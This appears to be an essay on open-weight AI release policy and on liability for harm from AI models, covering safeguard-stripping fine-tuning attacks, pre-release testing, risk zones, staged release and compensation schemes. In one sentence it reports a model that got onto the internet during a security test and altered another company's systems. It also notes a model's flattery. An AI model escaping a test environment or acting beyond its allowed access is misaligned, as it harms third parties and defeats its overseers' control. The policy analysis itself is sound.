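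An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to make a model with about a billion weights predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But 2 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or roughly 15 novels, so the method is far from making an attack impractical.

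Making a model more expensive to alter also protects less than it seems to, because one person who alters it can upload the result for everyone else. Filtering is still worth doing, since it costs the developer little and stops casual attempts, but it does not justify releasing a model that would be dangerous without it.

### Testing the worst version of a model

If people can strip a model's safeguards, a developer who tests it only with the safeguards in place learns little about what they could do with it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own models before release, by training them for harmful tasks or editing their weights, and then compare the results with what people can already do using other models.

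OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Özcan and colleagues report that the company had postponed the release, citing safety concerns. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading hosted model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Zhang says OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, says OpenAI went ahead partly because the model was behind the best hosted ones.

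Comparing a new model with models already available makes sense, because another model with the same abilities may add little danger. But every developer can use the previous release to excuse its own. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and they want developers to review the total periodically.

How much a reassuring result means also depends on how good the attack was. Tse and colleagues say that simulated attacks give a tighter upper limit on what a model can do. O'Brien and colleagues are rightly more cautious, because a different attack might succeed where theirs failed. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor at the Canadian AI institute Mila, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic said it could not confidently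 rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it can still restrict it if worse evidence emerges.

Zhang proposes that developers specify, before they run a test, the skills, knowledge, money and time they assume an attacker has. Medical researchers similarly write down how they will analyse a trial before it starts. Specifying the attacker in advance would make it harder for a developer to decide, after seeing a worrying result, that only an unrealistically strong attacker could have achieved it.

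### Three risk zones and the release of GLM-5.3

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 turns such tests into a decision about release. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that people have stripped of safeguards or trained for harm. The developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take precautions. The developer releases the model in stages, limits access to approved users, or hosts it while deciding whether to publish the weights.
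- **Red:** the model crosses a line set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification, and how well society could cope. An open-weight model should enter a stricter zone at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. No formula combines the four considerations, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

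Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first had vetted partners test the model, then widened access, including through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. This is Z.AI's own account, and Tse and colleagues do not report what the evaluations found.

A staged release gives the developer a period in which it can still withdraw the system. That is long enough to catch some flaws, since OpenAI recognised the flattery in its GPT-4o update within days. A staged release would probably not catch a confusion between two drugs that nobody noticed for a year and a half, because few developers would wait that long.

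If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, Tse and colleagues say only that "ecosystem-level responses" must take over. Much of that work would fall to hosting platforms, security teams and companies that sell DNA, none of which chose to release the model. This is a good reason to give outsiders some say before release.

### The case against heavy duties

Heavy duties before release could do the public a lot of harm if they lead developers to keep their best models closed. Some independent researchers and security teams would then be less able to protect people. Researchers can examine published weights for faults that the developer missed or concealed, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. Security teams can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own computers when they respond to an attack.

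Privacy and competition matter too. A hospital that runs its own model does not have to trust a company's promise about what happens to patients' records. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies have to rent essential technology from a few firms they can neither inspect nor control. By August 2025, people had shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, many presumably for purposes Alibaba would never have pursued itself.

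The evidence of catastrophic risk was also uncertain. AI Frontiers cites the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which found that AI's real-world effect on the ability to develop or use pandemic pathogens remained unclear. The commentary argues that governments should have evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence before they restrict a general-purpose technology. It also points out that other safeguards exist, since banks can block payments and suppliers can control dangerous materials.

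Perhaps the best objection is that hosted developers might write the standards. If reasonable care means what they do, such as monitoring customers and suspending accounts, an open-weight developer can never meet the standard, however careful it is. Making the developer liable for everything strangers do with the weights would have the same effect. Either rule could end open-weight releases without mentioning them, and would favour the companies that already dominate the market. The principle that responsibility follows control supports this objection.

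The point about evidence is weaker. Özcan and colleagues reply that waiting for clear proof of harm could be a serious mistake, because by then nobody could withdraw the model. A developer can end a delay at any time, although repeated delays could leave open-weight models permanently behind.

### The case for review before release

Özcan and colleagues want the degree of openness to depend on how much safety a developer has demonstrated. They note that without common standards, one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one after little testing.

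In August 2026, the United States' new voluntary programme for reviewing AI models apparently excluded open-weight ones, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should excuse that version from the same testing. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must already evaluate them and test them against attacks, even if they publish the weights.

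Reviewers can test an open-weight model with its safeguards already removed. This is a better reply than MacCarthy's to critics who say that reviewing such a model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy argues that people can also remove safeguards from hosted models, but this is not very convincing, since doing so is much easier with the weights.

MacCarthy would also ban models that fail. He accepts that foreign copies would remain, but expects a ban to work against the platforms and cloud companies most people rely on. The ban would work best on a developer that obeys it before publishing anything. A foreign developer could still publish, so he wants the United States to seek an agreement with China.

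The two sides are closer on testing than on bans. If necessary, AI Frontiers would accept a requirement for independent evaluation before release, with the findings shared with government institutes and a written explanation of the release decision. They disagree mainly about what should happen when the results are unclear, which will be common if tests cannot prove safety. AI Frontiers would normally allow the release, while MacCarthy wants companies to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level first.

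What a developer must do before release should depend on what duties after release could still achieve. If a model might help someone cause mass deaths, the developer should have to show, with independent testers, that even an altered version would add little to that danger. For flaws that users will want to repair, reasonable testing, a good release record and a working way to send warnings should be enough. Tse and colleagues would also apply much lighter checks to models well below the leading ones, which would spare most small projects.

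## Who pays when harm surfaces late or the developer is gone

Even careful developers will release systems with flaws that their tests missed, and some of those flaws will hurt people before anyone can warn them. If no one else pays for the harm, the injured person does. Protocol V does little to settle who should pay, because it gives people no right to compensation for injuries from old munitions.

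### Sharing the cost without assigning fault

Article 8 of Protocol V spreads the cost among its parties, regardless of who fired the munitions. Parties that are able to must help with clearance, support risk education, help victims recover and return to work and social life, and contribute to trust funds. A country that has never used a cluster bomb may therefore pay for victims' artificial legs even if the army that dropped the bombs pays nothing.

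This helps victims who could never prove whose shell injured them. But Article 8 sets no amounts, and each state judges for itself what it can afford. Shared funding also gives states little reason to be careful, because a state's contribution does not depend on how many munitions it leaves behind. The parties still discuss victim assistance, which UNODA lists among the topics of the September 2025 experts' meeting.

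Liability law gives an injured person a claim against a particular company, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to prevent harm. But the claim is worth something only if the person can identify the company, sue in time and collect the money.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. They must show that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985, and lawyers disagreed about whether those rules covered software. The new directive counts software as a product, whether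 it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud.

The recitals, or explanatory notes, in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) list AI systems among the software covered. They exclude information and "the mere source code of software", and they do not mention model weights. Weights are better seen as a component, which can be intangible under the directive, because they determine what a chatbot does when it runs, though a developer might argue that a file of weights is only information. If weights are a component and the clinic's chatbot injured a patient, the patient could claim the full amount from either the software firm or the original developer, and leave the two companies to divide the bill.

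A licence that disclaims all liability would not defeat the patient's claim, because the directive does not let companies limit their liability to injured people by contract. Ignorance of the flaw would also be a weak defence, because it succeeds only if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, and a few questions about the two drugs would have done so. The defence would be stronger if a model had picked up a trait from another model's lists of numbers before anyone knew this could happen. Countries have some freedom to remove the defence, and Finland, which has long excluded it, will continue to do so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

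The directive also makes it easier to prove what went wrong inside a model. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product is defective if the company does not. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

### Defects that arise after release

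A maker is normally not liable for a defect that arose after it released the product. It can still be liable if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within its control. Control includes "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". A firm that hosts a chatbot could therefore be liable if it leaves the chatbot's advice on medicines unchanged after a regulator's warning.

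It is harder to say whether an open-weight developer has control. The developer can publish new weights, so on a literal reading it still controls copies it cannot reach. But the recitals rule out liability for a missing update if the maker cannot control its installation, for example because the owner ignores it. A developer is therefore fairly safe from this kind of claim if it publishes a correction, but exposed if it could publish one and doesn't.

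The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates. It also creates a bad incentive, because a developer that dismisses the staff who could make updates may lose the "ability" on which its liability depends. The developer is still liable for flaws that were present at release, such as the drug confusion, whether or not it has kept control of the system.

### Free models and commercial ones

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a model therefore owes nothing under it, and the recitals extend the exemption in principle to non-profit organisations. If the clinic's software firm builds its product on the hobbyist's model, the firm alone has to pay for harm caused by the model's flaws.

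Giving a model away is not enough to qualify for the exemption, because the directive covers products that companies supply free of charge in the course of business. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, Januschewsky (2026) suggests that the exemption probably would not cover a free tool on a company's website. A large developer that publishes weights to attract customers probably would not qualify either.

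Small software companies get a narrower concession. A manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree not to recover compensation from them, but the injured person can still sue them.

### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted only three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since become at least the fourth to finish. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, Januschewsky reports, while Austria's draft had not reached parliament as a government bill by 4 December.

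These delays matter because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. A patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the older rules, or sue the government for being late.

### A flaw found twelve years after release

The directive normally ends a maker's liability ten years after it places the product on the market. A company that releases a model in January 2027 would therefore normally not be liable for a serious flaw discovered in 2039. The limit is 25 years if a personal injury appeared too slowly for the victim to sue within ten. Within either limit, the victim has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable.

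Suppose the flaw made a pension app miscalculate withdrawals, and a retired teacher lost €40,000. She would have no claim under the directive, even if the company had released the app only last year. The directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, and its recitals exclude purely economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent, and that the directive does not make companies that sell such agents repay lost money. The teacher would have to rely on national contract or negligence law, which has its own time limits.

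Suppose that in 2028 a chatbot built on the model told a patient to take the wrong drug. The drug slowly damaged his kidneys, and doctors discovered the damage only in 2039. His claim against the developer can succeed because the 25-year limit runs until 2052.

A third person takes the wrong drug in 2039 and collapses the next day. She has no claim against the developer, although the flaw is the same and nobody knew about it until then. The directive's extension applies only to injuries that are slow to appear, and hers appeared at once. There is no similar extension for flaws that stay hidden for more than ten years.

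She may still be able to sue the software firm, whose own ten-year liability period runs until 2041 if it placed its chatbot on the market in 2031. A substantial modification also starts a new period, but a minor update does not. People injured late will therefore often have to sue the company that last substantially modified the product, and that company may know little about the original flaw.

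In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people in the teacher's position to prove claims based on a company's fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among several companies. Lawmakers are divided over reviving such rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

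### American cases and bills

American courts have decided much less. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the company's chatbots, took his own life in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its defects rather than the ideas or expressions in it, but left open whether a language model is itself a product. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

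A lawsuit over a chatbot's drug advice could depend on whether the court treats the advice as part of the app's design or as an idea. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, but suggested that faulty software might be. A developer would compare its chatbot to the book. A patient harmed by the advice has the better argument, because nobody wrote the dangerous sentence and the software produced it by malfunctioning.

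The proposed AI LEAD Act would remove much of this doubt. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let people harmed by defective systems sue in federal court. It would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, which would make them easier to sue but would not ensure that they could pay.

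Time limits are a problem in the United States too. Florida, for example, generally bars claims over harm from using a product more than 12 years after its first buyer received it. Like the EU, it makes an exception for injuries that appear late. It also suspends the time limit while a manufacturer's managers know about a defect and actively conceal it. The EU directive has no such rule and would benefit from one.

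### What a buyer takes on when a developer goes bankrupt

Character.AI, the service at the centre of the Garcia case, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says the service will keep running and users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

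A company that buys a failed developer's AI service is responsible for how it runs the service after the sale. It may not be liable for earlier harm, because American bankruptcy courts can approve a sale "free and clear" of many claims against the old company. People harmed before the sale then have to share what is left of the old company, including the sale price, with its other creditors.

Undisclosed flaws are the hardest to deal with. When General Motors went through bankruptcy in 2009, a new company bought most of the business free of many old claims, but agreed to carry out recalls of the old company's cars. In 2014 it recalled millions of them because a faulty ignition switch could cut the engine and disable the airbags. Some employees knew of the defect before the sale. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the new company could not use the sale order to block certain claims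 by owners who had not received proper notice. Liability for a hidden flaw can therefore survive a sale, but it took the owners years of litigation to establish this.

The recall agreement is the more useful precedent for AI. A court could approve the sale of a developer on condition that the buyer keeps the release records, receives reports of flaws and sends warnings about older models. Without this condition, the buyer of a failed open-weight developer might take its staff and computers and ignore the weights it had published. If there is no buyer, a regulator or library could hold the records, which would cost little compared with compensation and let others keep looking for faults.

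The EU directive lets victims sue certain other companies when they cannot sue the maker. If the product came from outside the EU, they can claim against its importer. If they cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or name its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it does not answer within a month. When nobody liable can pay, Article 8(5) allows but does not require governments to compensate victims through special schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue".

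### Deposits, bounties and Florida's pythons

Some hazards have no owner to sue. *Python Hunting*, by Stone and Stone, compares abandoned robots with the Burmese pythons that pet owners probably released into Florida's Everglades. The snakes multiplied and devastated the native wildlife, and the state cannot identify the people who released them. A self-driving taxi could similarly keep working after its owner dies or goes out of business. The article excludes military remnants such as landmines because the rules of war presumably cover them.

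Stone and Stone would have owners register each risky robot and pay a fee based on how hard the robot would be to catch. The owner would get some or all of the fee back after disposing of the robot properly. If the owner abandoned the robot, the fee would go to whoever captured it. A regulator could test for abandonment by telling the owner to make the robot carry out an instruction within a set time.

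Most of this would not work for open-weight models. Every downloaded copy would fail the control test on its first day, and nobody can collect a fee on each copy when copying is free. A bounty would be worse, because people could copy a model many times and ask to be paid for deleting the copies. But a developer could pay one deposit when it releases a model and get it back after maintaining records and warnings for an agreed number of years. If the developer disappeared, the deposit would be used to pay somebody else to do that work. Hobbyists would have to be charged little or nothing, because they could not otherwise afford to publish.

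### Making the responsible companies pay

The American Superfund law of 1980 makes present owners of a contaminated site pay to clean it up, along with past owners, companies that sent waste there and some of those that transported it. They can be liable even if they broke no law at the time, and the government can often recover the whole cost from one of them. A trust fund pays for the cleanup when nobody responsible can be found or can afford it.

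Companies have carried out or paid for much of the clean-up, but more than 1,300 sites remain on the national priority list. The industry taxes that funded the trust fund expired in 1995, and the money they had raised ran out by 2003. Taxpayers then covered most of the cost of the orphaned sites until Congress restored taxes on chemicals and oil in 2021 and 2022. In *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992), Acton and Dixon of the research organisation RAND found that 88 per cent of what insurers spent on Superfund claims went on lawyers and other transaction costs. Superfund pays for cleaning up land but does not compensate people who fall ill.

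A similar law for AI would give every company a strong reason to check the models it builds on, since it could have to pay the whole bill. It could also ruin a hobbyist whose small contribution ended up in a model that thousands of clinics use. Congress addressed a similar problem in 2002 by exempting many people who had sent only tiny amounts of waste to a site. An AI law would need such an exemption from the start. It would also have to rely on imperfect provenance tests to establish whose model was involved.

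### Levies and insurance pools

Mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos, tends to appear decades after exposure, when the employer may have closed and nobody can trace its insurer. Since 2014, Britain has charged current employers' liability insurers a levy to compensate these victims. Payments began at 80 per cent of the average award in a civil claim and rose to the full average in 2015. People diagnosed before 25 July 2012 cannot claim, so the scheme excludes older cases, much as Protocol V does.

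A levy on AI developers could compensate people harmed by a system whose developer is gone, and people who have run out of time to sue, such as the patient who collapsed in 2039. Governments could charge commercial developers according to their revenue and exempt those below a threshold, which would protect small firms and volunteers. The main drawback is that careful developers would help pay for harm caused by careless ones. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, but they have little evidence yet on how often particular models injure people, so early premiums would be partly guesswork.

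The American nuclear industry has a pool that collects most of its money only after an accident. Each operator buys its own insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all operators must contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. This gives them a reason to watch each other's safety, although no accident has yet been expensive enough to test the pool. A similar pool might suit the few companies that train the largest AI models, but it would not work for small developers, who could not pay their share, or for a company that had already gone bankrupt.

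### Public money

Public funding places no burden on small developers and does not depend on any company surviving. But it gives developers the least reason to be careful, because they keep the profits while taxpayers cover the losses. Governments may also pay too little. Britain's publicly funded scheme for vaccine injuries pays a flat £120,000, and only to people who are at least 60 per cent disabled. The American programme, funded by a tax on each dose, has no such threshold and can cover medical costs and lost earnings. The two countries differ in other ways, such as the cost of health care, so the source of funding explains only part of the gap.

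Taxpayers have the most reason to pay when the government has exempted the developer from liability. The EU exempts non-commercial open-source software because the public benefits from research and innovation. If a volunteer's model injures someone and no company built a product on it, the victim should not bear the cost of that policy alone. Companies that can pay should still pay first. When a commercial developer has disappeared, a levy is fairer than taxation because the industry that profited would cover the loss.
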